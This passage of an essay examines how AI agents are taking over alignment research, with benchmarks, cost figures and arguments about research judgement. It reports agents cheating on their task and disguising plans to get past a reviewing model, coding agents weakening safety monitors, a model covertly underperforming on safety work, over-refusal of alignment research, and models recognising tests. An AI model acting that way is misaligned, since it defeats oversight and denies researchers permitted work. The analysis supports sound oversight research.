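The directions did help. Agents without them quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people had. More detailed instructions made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full-scale training instead of first running a small experiment to test an idea. Giving the agents a large set of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, worked much worse than giving them the vague directions.

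### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The second study was closer to the everyday work of fixing a model that behaves badly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for training methods to correct ten known failures in small, publicly available models.

People again set up the problem. They chose the ten failures and, for each one, three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for the agents to improve on and a further test that the agents never saw. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers from a model. They chose target models that did badly enough to leave room for improvement. They banned the agents from using test data or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

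For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the target model for about half an hour, and shared its score with the others. Before training could start, a Claude model checked the code against the rules, and another check compared the code with the paper.

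The scoring rewarded methods that improved results on every benchmark. Each benchmark's score was the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that the method closed, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counted as 50 per cent. The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that achieved perfection on three benchmarks but no improvement on a fourth would therefore get zero, although its ordinary average would be 75 per cent.

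| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
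| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

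For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the test the agents hadn't seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Somebody still has to decide whether a more honest model is worth that loss, because the score can't settle that question.

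To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method for each of the seven beat the best human idea.

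This comparison is lopsided too, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and could not revise it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved all the benchmarks and passed the check on the model's other abilities. After such a result, an experienced researcher would normally change something and try again.

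A second comparison bears more directly on Clark's remark about research directions. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and the two sets did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. All the runs had access to published research, most of it presumably by people, so human ideas still mattered. But once people had chosen a failure and a way of measuring it, the agents didn't need a person to suggest how to fix the failure. In the April study, vague directions had helped by keeping the agents from all doing the same thing, but in the August study, exploring more widely made no visible difference to the agents' scores.

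### Who checks the agents

Detecting cheating also became more automated between the two studies. In August, a Claude model searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, and a second review by Claude confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others made training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report as winners came from an attempt caught cheating.

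The 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. People had built the checks and decided what counted as cheating, which they could do partly because the failures were already familiar.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was working towards that audit, while Anthropic's training also has to deal with problems outside the ten.

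Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They point out that a new or rare failure may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to improve. Running an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the study paid its human researchers.

### Ordinary work at OpenAI

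Both Anthropic studies used problems that people had carefully prepared. OpenAI has tried to measure how well agents do the tasks its researchers give them in an ordinary week. Its figures cover all its research, not only alignment, but much of the work is similar.

OpenAI published the latest figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents may have improved, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

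The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded unaided 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, a job that Fitts and his colleagues thought among the worst to give a person. They succeeded unaided only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for serving models (running finished models so that people can use them). The claim that "AI writes the code" can therefore be true of most code and badly wrong about some of it.

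If 46 of 100 tasks succeed without help, the other 54 need help or fail. The researcher has to identify those 54 while other agents are working, and can't rely on an agent's report that it has finished. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at the peak of an average day.

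OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described the work that people still did. They set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expected researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

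People may not keep supplying the ideas. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

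So far, automation doesn't seem to have reduced the amount of human work on safety. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in working weeks, rose by 77 per cent between January and September. New staff, transfers from other teams and a security incident in July all contributed. In the same report, the median researcher surveyed said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. Anthropic's managers gave a lower figure a year earlier, but they worked at a different company, and both questions were hypothetical.

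Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that AI developers disclose a broader measure, the share of their research and development that AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic found that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's own research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, with work weighted by how long it would take people. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude itself produced some of the underlying ratings, so an outside check would be useful. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

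### Four kinds of research work

The evidence so far shows which tasks agents have managed. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a March 2026 memo for a team that does and funds alignment research, David Demitri Africa tried to predict which tasks agents would manage next. Africa (2026) argues that five things determine how fast a task is automated: how easily someone can check the result, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields it combines. These factors tend to go together, so the memo groups tasks into four categories.

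| Category | Example from alignment research | Africa's expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Specified execution | Run a standard set of evaluations on a new model | Almost entirely automated within 6 to 12 months |
| B. Open-ended technical work | Design a new evaluation for flattery, or adapt a known method to a new setting | Progress likely, but slower in theory than in experiments |
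| C. Formalization | Define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | AI helps with brainstorming, with no sudden change within 18 months |
| D. Strategic judgement | Decide which threats the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

"Deceptive alignment" is when a model pretends to share its developers' aims. This is easy to define, but it is much harder to write a test that catches it and nothing else. Africa thought most of his team's research was stuck at this stage, and reports that three of its five research agendas explicitly lacked the right precise questions.

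He advised the team to concentrate its own people on C and D, build tools to take over A, and direct grants to B and C. He also said it should basically stop hiring people mainly to carry out specified work, and look instead for researchers with good taste and people who are good at getting work out of AI.

Later evidence supports the prediction about A fairly well, though OpenAI's 25 per cent for serving code suggests that some specified work is harder than it looks. B has moved faster than a reader of the memo might expect. A month after Africa wrote it, Wen and colleagues published new training methods that their agents had invented, and inventing a training method is open-ended work. Africa had mentioned one reason this might happen, which is that trying many things can partly replace intuition in experimental machine learning.

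Both Anthropic studies left C to people. Human researchers had devised weak-to-strong supervision years earlier to formalize the vague worry that people will be unable to supervise smarter machines, and people had turned each of the ten failures into benchmarks before any agent started work. Neither study tested whether agents could do this. Africa admits that his evidence about D was also mostly negative. Nobody he had heard from was claiming to have automated it, which doesn't show that AI can't do it.

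### Permissions, context and refusals

The leftovers that Hollnagel and Woods describe include both trivial and very hard tasks, and alignment researchers have some of each. According to Africa, Anthropic attributed the remaining limits on its automation to Claude's lack of context and tools. An agent can't know what a team agreed in conversation, or that last month's results came from a faulty dataset, unless somebody writes it down, so people write shared documents for it. This is clerical work, although choosing what an agent needs to know can take a good understanding of the project.

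People also grant permissions. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a fault in a data-processing system, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer can say yes in a second, but knowing whether to do so may require understanding the fault, the repair and whatever else depends on that system, none of which the engineer worked on. The consequences aren't always trivial. EconoTimes cites an October incident report in which OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

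Refusals create another kind of leftover. Africa reports internal evidence from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, that Claude too often refused to help with alignment research. It probably refused because a researcher who wants to test whether a model will deceive people has to ask for deceptive behaviour. A person then has to rephrase the request or do the work, even though the model may be able to do it.

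AI agents are taking over some of researchers' small jobs. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got good at such problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Something may be lost when these sessions end, because people who come with a technical problem often also learn what their colleagues are doing.

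### Which rule the companies follow

No company has announced that it divides alignment research by the leftover rule. The closest thing to such a statement comes from Africa, relaying an account by Adam Jones, who writes that Anthropic seemed to want all its employees to hand over to AI whatever parts of their work they could. Staff then report the limits they run into, and Anthropic passes these on to the teams that train the next models. This adds a step to leftover allocation, because the work AI can't yet do becomes a list of things to automate.

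Researchers give different reasons in print. Wen and colleagues write that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so time spent on well-specified problems is taken from the vaguer, riskier work that most needs human judgement. Africa similarly calls formalization and strategy his team's comparative advantage. In economics, this means being better at something relative to the other things one could be doing, which is different from the comparison rule.

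Suppose an hour of a researcher's work is worth 3 points if spent reading transcripts and 10 if spent framing questions, while an hour of a machine's work is worth 2 and 1. The comparison rule gives both jobs to the researcher, who is better at both. If the researcher splits the hour evenly between them, the total is 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 points. If the researcher spends the whole hour framing questions while the machine reads transcripts, the total is 10 + 2 = 12. So it can make sense to give the transcripts to a machine even when a person reads them better.

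This reasoning is closest to the economic rule of comparative advantage, which values an hour of a researcher's time by the best other use of it. It is also a better argument than the one behind the leftover rule. When researchers are scarce and machines are cheap, the two rules give people nearly the same job. But if a team had more human hours than good questions, comparative advantage would send people back to reading transcripts, while the leftover rule would keep the reading with the machine and leave people with less to do.

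Taken task by task, current practice looks like this.

| Task | Who does it in late 2026 | Which rule would give this result |
|---|---|---|
| Write research code | AI, for almost all of it at Anthropic | Leftover, and comparison where AI writes it better |
| Read transcripts | Mostly AI at Anthropic | Leftover, and comparison only if AI reads better |
| Find a training method for a problem with a score | AI, in both Anthropic studies | Leftover and probably comparison |
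| Catch cheating agents | People and AI | Neither clearly, since the work is shared |
| Choose and inspect benchmarks | People, in both Anthropic studies | Unknown, because neither study tried AI at it |
| Set research priorities | People | Leftover if AI isn't good enough, comparison if people are better |
| Approve releases and important changes | People | Neither |

The last row is the clearest exception to the leftover rule. Claude could have put its own repair into use but asked an engineer first. A strict leftover rule would give that decision to a machine as soon as one could make it acceptably. People keep such decisions because they want control over what AI systems do, whether or not a machine would decide well.

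Researchers can also take a task back at any time, which makes the arrangement flexible in Bailey's sense. At OpenAI they often have to, because most of the two-to-four-hour tasks they delegate still don't succeed without help. Part of their job is then whatever the agent failed to finish that day, which nobody chose in advance and which may be different next week.

Leftover allocation describes fairly well where alignment research is heading, though people also reserve some decisions for themselves. It is a less accurate description of what anyone intends. Under the comparison rule, people would keep reading transcripts if they still do it better, but at Anthropic, Claude now does most of that work.

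## The judgements that remain with alignment researchers

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code and reading most of the transcripts at Anthropic, while people still set priorities, chose how to measure progress and decided what surprising results meant. The worry about leftover allocation is that the decisions left to people are rare, ambiguous and very hard. These properties don't have to go together. Renewing a software licence is rare but easy, and proving a theorem can be very hard even though mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof.

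### Rare in a project, common in a week

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, proposals and results are worth pursuing. Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of the time Anthropic's researchers spend on alignment. He meant this as reassurance that, even if AI never acquires taste, researchers will get far more done once it does all the engineering.

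But suppose a researcher with one project spends 2 hours of a 40-hour week on such decisions. If AI takes over the other 38 hours, the researcher could supervise up to twenty projects and would spend the whole week making these decisions. The real number would be lower, because checking the agents' work also takes time. Bainbridge's operators sat waiting for an alarm that seldom came, whereas this researcher would face decisions all day, even though they are rare in each project.

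The time a decision takes is also a poor measure of how much it matters. A mentor in Anthropic's Fellows Program can choose a project in an afternoon, and that choice commits two research fellows for the program's four months, each with $15,000 a month to spend on computing.

Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, disputed the idea that such decisions are rare. In his reply to Leike's essay, mentioned earlier, he pointed to the dozens of small judgements in writing a new codebase. He concluded that judgement is needed throughout research, so nobody can pick out the part that needs it and check only that. Leike answered that there are many such judgements but most of them arguably don't matter much.

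Leike counts the occasions when a researcher stops to decide something, while Pfau counts every choice that could have gone another way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The sessions covered all kinds of coding, but if alignment research is similar, researchers make few decisions partly because they have handed the many small ones to agents, probably without thinking of them as decisions.

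### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Researchers can test whether a judgement is ambiguous by asking several experts the same question and counting how often they agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research proposals. They wanted to benchmark how well AI models judge such proposals, which requires right answers, or at least answers that experienced people share.

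The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked backwards to questions that might have prompted it. The team threw out questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45. Claude then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of automated selection, with some human guidance, cut these to three per question, or 135 in total. One of the 135 is about whether a model that has worked inside a monitoring system learns enough about it, for instance from its response delays, to attack it more successfully than a model that has only read the specification.

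Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and a 5 meant something an experienced full-time researcher might propose. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, first alone, with about six minutes for each. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about four minutes per proposal, and revised their scores.

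Baig and colleagues measured agreement between researchers in different pairs, who had not discussed the proposals with each other. The figures below are for proposals answering the same question. Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent.

| Preferences counted | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
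| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |

Baig and colleagues emphasize the rise in agreement from 53 to 68 per cent, which required both discussion and counting only the confident preferences. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. It may have helped people recognize when they had good reason to be sure, because agreement rose for the confident preferences and fell for the rest. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave no such improvement. But the 68 per cent applies to fewer than one comparison in five, and for the others the researchers did no better than chance at predicting their colleagues' preferences.

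The recorded discussions give some idea why. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 37 per cent, somebody had misread the proposal, found it confusing, didn't know about earlier work, or was unsure how far the proposal had to answer the question. More time and better writing would presumably remove many of these. In another 23 per cent, the researchers made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. These disagreements have an answer, but finding it may require carrying out the project. In 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. One liked a study of whether attacks on a model leave traces, seeing it as a simple and necessary first step, while another thought it obvious. Both kept their original rankings after discussing it, and it isn't clear that any experiment could settle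 the matter.

The judgement is ambiguous, but less so than one would conclude from the 53 per cent, because part of that figure comes from tired or hurried reading.

### What the filtering does

To turn these scores into a benchmark, Baig and colleagues took pairs of proposals that a single researcher had scored, including pairs that answered different questions. They kept a pair only if the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals.

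They estimated expert accuracy on these 92 pairs at 77 per cent. For many pairs, no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so they drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal at random and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. Seven pairs always tied, which left 85.

The estimate varies considerably with the method. Choosing at random which surplus pairs to drop gives 70 to 82 per cent. Counting only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals gives 83 per cent. Leaving out the four most frequent proposals gives about 70 per cent. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with that person.

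Filtering is reasonable in a benchmark, because questions with near-random answer keys are of little use for training or testing a model. But it removes most of the ambiguity that makes the job difficult, and a researcher choosing next year's projects can't skip the pairs that seem close. For an ordinary pair, 53 per cent better estimates how often a colleague would agree. The 77 per cent figure describes cases where somebody was already sure and saw a large difference.

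Neither figure is an accuracy in the usual sense. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better. Whenever two researchers disagree, exactly one of them is right. With 53 per cent agreement, their average accuracy can therefore be at most 53 + 47 ÷ 2 = 76.5 per cent, and only if they are never wrong together. A more realistic guess is that each is right with the same probability *p* and that their mistakes are independent. Then

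agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 53 per cent gives a *p* of about 62 per cent, and agreement of 77 per cent gives a *p* of about 87 per cent. The researchers are right less often than these figures suggest if they share blind spots, as people from the same few programmes might.

### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so only Fable 5 was distinguishable from guessing, and only just. The order of the models is mostly noise. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56 per cent, while the much more capable Opus 5 scored 51. Without the four most frequent proposals, Haiku's score fell to 40.

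If the researchers' preferred answers are right 87 per cent of the time, as the calculation above suggests, even a model that always picked the better proposal would score only 87 per cent.

Part of the models' trouble was that they considered how well a proposal answered its question, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 31 per cent of the time if it could see the question and 47 per cent if it couldn't. When the proposals answered different questions and it could see them, it agreed 69 per cent of the time. Only 18 pairs shared a question, but this looks more like a fault that training could correct than a complete lack of taste.

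Fable 5 also improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason. Leike reported in January that Anthropic had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and guessed that the tasks it had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning. His guess seems to hold for most of the models on this benchmark, though Fable 5 may be an early exception.

Baig and colleagues conclude that models trail human researchers, which is true of researchers who have discussed the proposals with a colleague. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 59 per cent of the time even when they were confident, scored the proposals two points apart, and were comparing answers to different questions. Those weren't exactly the pairs that Fable 5 judged, but the gap between its result and theirs is too small to show that a researcher working alone would have beaten it. The human advantage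 may come largely from discussion, which the models didn't have.

None of the models came out after July 2026, and there seem to be no published scores for newer ones. Models have been improving fast, so the gap may already have closed. It may also remain, because the more capable models of early 2026 were no better at this than the less capable ones.

In a small trial in December 2025, the same team entered two AI-written proposals in the real selection for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. People had picked these two from 40. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. None of the selectors noticed that an AI had written them.

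### Designing experiments and choosing questions

Models do much better at another part of research taste. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests models on problems that somebody else has picked. The model plans an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. The eight tasks are typical of advanced AI research, and 24 human experts did the same work.

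The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, though the factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The leading models' computing advantage had been doubling every three months since December 2025, but their final scores had improved much more slowly, with no sudden acceleration.

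Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Choosing research questions may not remain a human talent. In Sherburn's tasks, every experiment returns a result, so a model can learn within hours that its idea was bad. It may take a year to find out whether a proposal for a new line of safety research was good, and even then people may disagree. Quick, clear feedback is close to Kahneman and Klein's condition for sound intuition, and that condition applies to people as well as machines. Without such feedback, choosing questions is hard for researchers to learn, as it is for models.

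### Tasks that people also do badly

Pfau developed his argument with three colleagues at the AI Security Institute. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. With a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, somebody can check whether the work succeeded, and experts agree about it. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and competent experts may disagree about it.

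Fuzzy tasks can be easy. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one, so developers can train a model on people's answers. Fuzzy tasks are harder when people's judgement is systematically wrong, because collecting more answers repeats the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research contains several such tasks, and that they matter most when somebody has to decide whether a new model is safe to use. They call the basis for this decision an overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that the model isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The assessment might be a formal report, a collection of experiments or one person's opinion.

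In the early stage of automation they describe, AI agents improve models on measures that people have chosen, build test environments and monitor other models. People set the direction and put together the assessment, so they still make most of the judgements it depends on. Anthropic's studies of automated researchers roughly fit this stage. In the later stage, agents invent the measures and the theories behind them, and write more and more of the assessment. People then act like a research funder, reading what comes in and deciding what to support. The assessments may gradually come to use concepts that people don't know.

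One of the hard tasks at either stage is deciding what a proxy shows, a proxy being something researchers can measure in place of what they care about. They can't put a possibly dangerous model in charge of a power station and see whether it behaves, so they give it honesty tests, examine its internal workings, and try out their methods on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much a good result on an honesty test implies about how the model would behave at the power station. A model that scores 98 per cent may be honest, or it may have recognized the test, and researchers can't tell which from the score.

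Bowkis and colleagues also count steering a whole body of research as a hard fuzzy task, and TASTE is some evidence that they are right. Otherwise, their evidence that people do these tasks badly is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because somebody could eventually test the idea. In alignment, the corresponding test may be using a dangerous model, after which recovery could be impossible.

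This argument is good for very capable models but weaker for today's. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, and researchers who misjudge such a model can usually discover and correct the mistake. Leike's plan also relies on this, as he expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a model about as good as they are at alignment research. The disagreement is over how long people will be able to check models' work this way, and whether they would notice when they no longer could.

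### Ten papers with one assumption

Combining the evidence is a separate problem, because a researcher can read every paper correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Suppose that before reading the papers a researcher thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is scheming, so the odds are 1 to 4. If the model isn't scheming, every experiment will give a reassuring result. If it is, each experiment still has a 50 per cent chance of giving one. All ten results are reassuring. If they are independent, the researcher multiplies the odds by ½ ten times:

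¼ × (½)¹⁰ = 1/4,096.

The chance of scheming is now about 1 in 4,100, which sounds very safe.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong the experiments give reassuring results whatever the model is like. Then a scheming model would produce ten reassuring results with probability

0.9 × (½)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101.

The odds become ¼ × 0.101, or about 1 to 40. Scheming is now about a hundred times more likely than before, although none of the papers contains a mistake.

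The chance would stay at about 2.4 per cent however many reassuring results the agents produced using the same theory, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong. One good test of the theory would therefore be worth more than a thousand further experiments that assume it.

Leike suggests that researchers could compensate for the models' weak taste by having the models try many things, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. This is a good remedy for chance results, but it does nothing about a shared assumption, which the replications will also make. Replying to Pfau, Leike agreed that correlated errors were a worry, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to adjust their instructions to the agents when they found such errors.

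People would first have to find the connections between papers. In the example, the researcher was told that the papers shared a theory and how likely that theory was to be wrong. A real researcher would have to notice the shared theory and guess how likely it was to be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some connections are obvious, such as using the same technique, while others may be invisible. Agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, and so may reviewers who learned the subject from the same people.

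### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Human research already has all these problems. Bowkis and colleagues argue that they get worse when AI does the research, partly because there is more research to read and partly because the errors differ from human ones. An agent might name a file that tests for scheming "scheming_test.py", revealing the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a human reviewer might not think to look for it.

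They also expect training to concentrate errors where reviewers don't see them. In an invented example, human researchers make 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 80. Developers then train agents on the reviewers' approval, and the agents learn to avoid most of the errors that reviewers catch. The agents make 30 errors, of which reviewers catch 10.

| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share caught |
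|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Trained agents | 30 | 10 | 20 | 33% |

On these numbers, 20 errors get past review whether agents or people do the work, so this kind of pressure doesn't by itself make the research less reliable. But the reviewers' job is much harder, and a reviewer who used to find 80 errors and now finds 10 may well conclude that hardly any remain. The research gets worse if the agents learn to hide errors as well as avoid them, for instance by describing doubtful results more confidently.

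The reviewer's task has the same name but different content, as critics of the substitution myth would expect. It has also become harder, because the errors in papers are now mostly the ones that reviewers miss. This is neither a selection effect nor a dependence effect, since reviewers may still see every paper, easy or hard, and may be just as skilled as before.

Bowkis and colleagues assume throughout that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research. This may be optimistic, since *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks.

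The leftover rule assigns people whatever machines can't do, whether or not people can do it. Perhaps neither can interpret an honesty test or weigh ten connected papers, and Price and others complained that no list could handle such cases. A company that leaves such a decision to its researchers makes them responsible for it, but they may not be good at it.

### Eight reports from one red-teaming run

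Most plans for automating alignment research assume that people can hand over the routine work and keep the judgement. frmsaul, for example, suggests giving AI the tasks with a number to improve, so that people can decide which numbers are worth improving, work out what could go wrong and interpret surprising results. This works only if people don't also hand over some of the judgement when they hand over the tasks.

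Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent doing this has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to construct the situation, how to interpret what the model did, and how to present the results. The task looks suitable for automation despite these decisions because the result is usually a percentage.

In an invented example, a team tells an agent to find out how often a customer-service model deceives customers. The agent writes ten scenarios and runs 50 conversations in each. In 15 of the 500 conversations, the model makes a false statement despite having information that contradicts it. In 40 others, it leaves out something the customer obviously needs to know. In another 30, it promises a delivery date with no way to tell whether the parcel will arrive by then.

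The agent has to decide whether leaving something out counts as deception, and whether a baseless promise is a lie or a guess. It can then report either the average over all ten scenarios or the result for the worst one, in which a customer asks for a refund.

| What counts as deception | Average of all scenarios | Refund scenario |
|---|---|---|
| False statements only | 3% | 24% |
| False statements and omissions | 11% | 40% |
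| False statements and baseless promises | 9% | 30% |
| All three | 17% | 46% |

The same 500 conversations therefore support eight different reports, all accurate, but the person who decides whether to release the model sees only one. If that report gives the figure as 3 per cent, the agent has already made much of the decision, although officially the agent only ran a test and the person kept the judgement.

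The choice of scenarios may matter even more. If the agent had not included a refund scenario, the false statements would have fallen to 3 in 450 conversations, less than 1 per cent. If the model detected from something in the set-up that this was a test, all eight figures could be too low.

This also happens outside alignment and AI. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes how scientists' decisions in analysing noisy biological data can lead to entirely different conclusions, and how one scientist may approve of a decision that another seriously objects to. Senior researchers who rely on a student's analysis have always accepted many choices without seeing them. But they have usually done such analyses themselves in the past, and they can ask a student who remembers why the refund scenario was included.

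Leike's reply that most small choices don't matter is probably right. The colour of a plot, for example, doesn't affect anyone's safety. But it is hard to tell beforehand which choices do matter. In the example, the team could require the agent to report all eight figures, and a glance at the table would show that the definition of deception and the refund scenario deserve some thought. If all eight had come out between 2 and 4 per cent, nobody would need to think about either. So people can recover some of the judgement with little effort, but only if somebody has thought to vary the choice in question, and they are unlikely to vary one that seems as trivial as a file name.

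A team could measure how much the judgement hidden in such work matters by giving the same loosely worded request to several agents and several researchers and comparing the figures they produce. If the figures were close together, the judgement would hardly matter, and the team could safely hand it over. If they ranged from 3 to 46 per cent, a researcher who kept only the final decision would keep little of the judgement that affects the result.

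## Would alignment researchers lose the basis of their judgement?

The fear that leftover allocation would spoil alignment researchers' judgement rests on five premises:

1. AI will take over the routine research.
2. People will keep the hard judgements.
3. Those judgements depend on doing routine research.
4. Nothing else will supply what that research supplied.
5. People will still need their judgement after it has declined.

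If all five premises are true, researchers will get worse at judging AI's work while safety still depends on their judging it well. But the premises are in some tension, because the faster AI improves, the sooner it will take over the routine research and the sooner it may take over the judgements too. The argument is most troubling if AI gets good at routine work soon and at judgement much later.

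### How much routine work has gone

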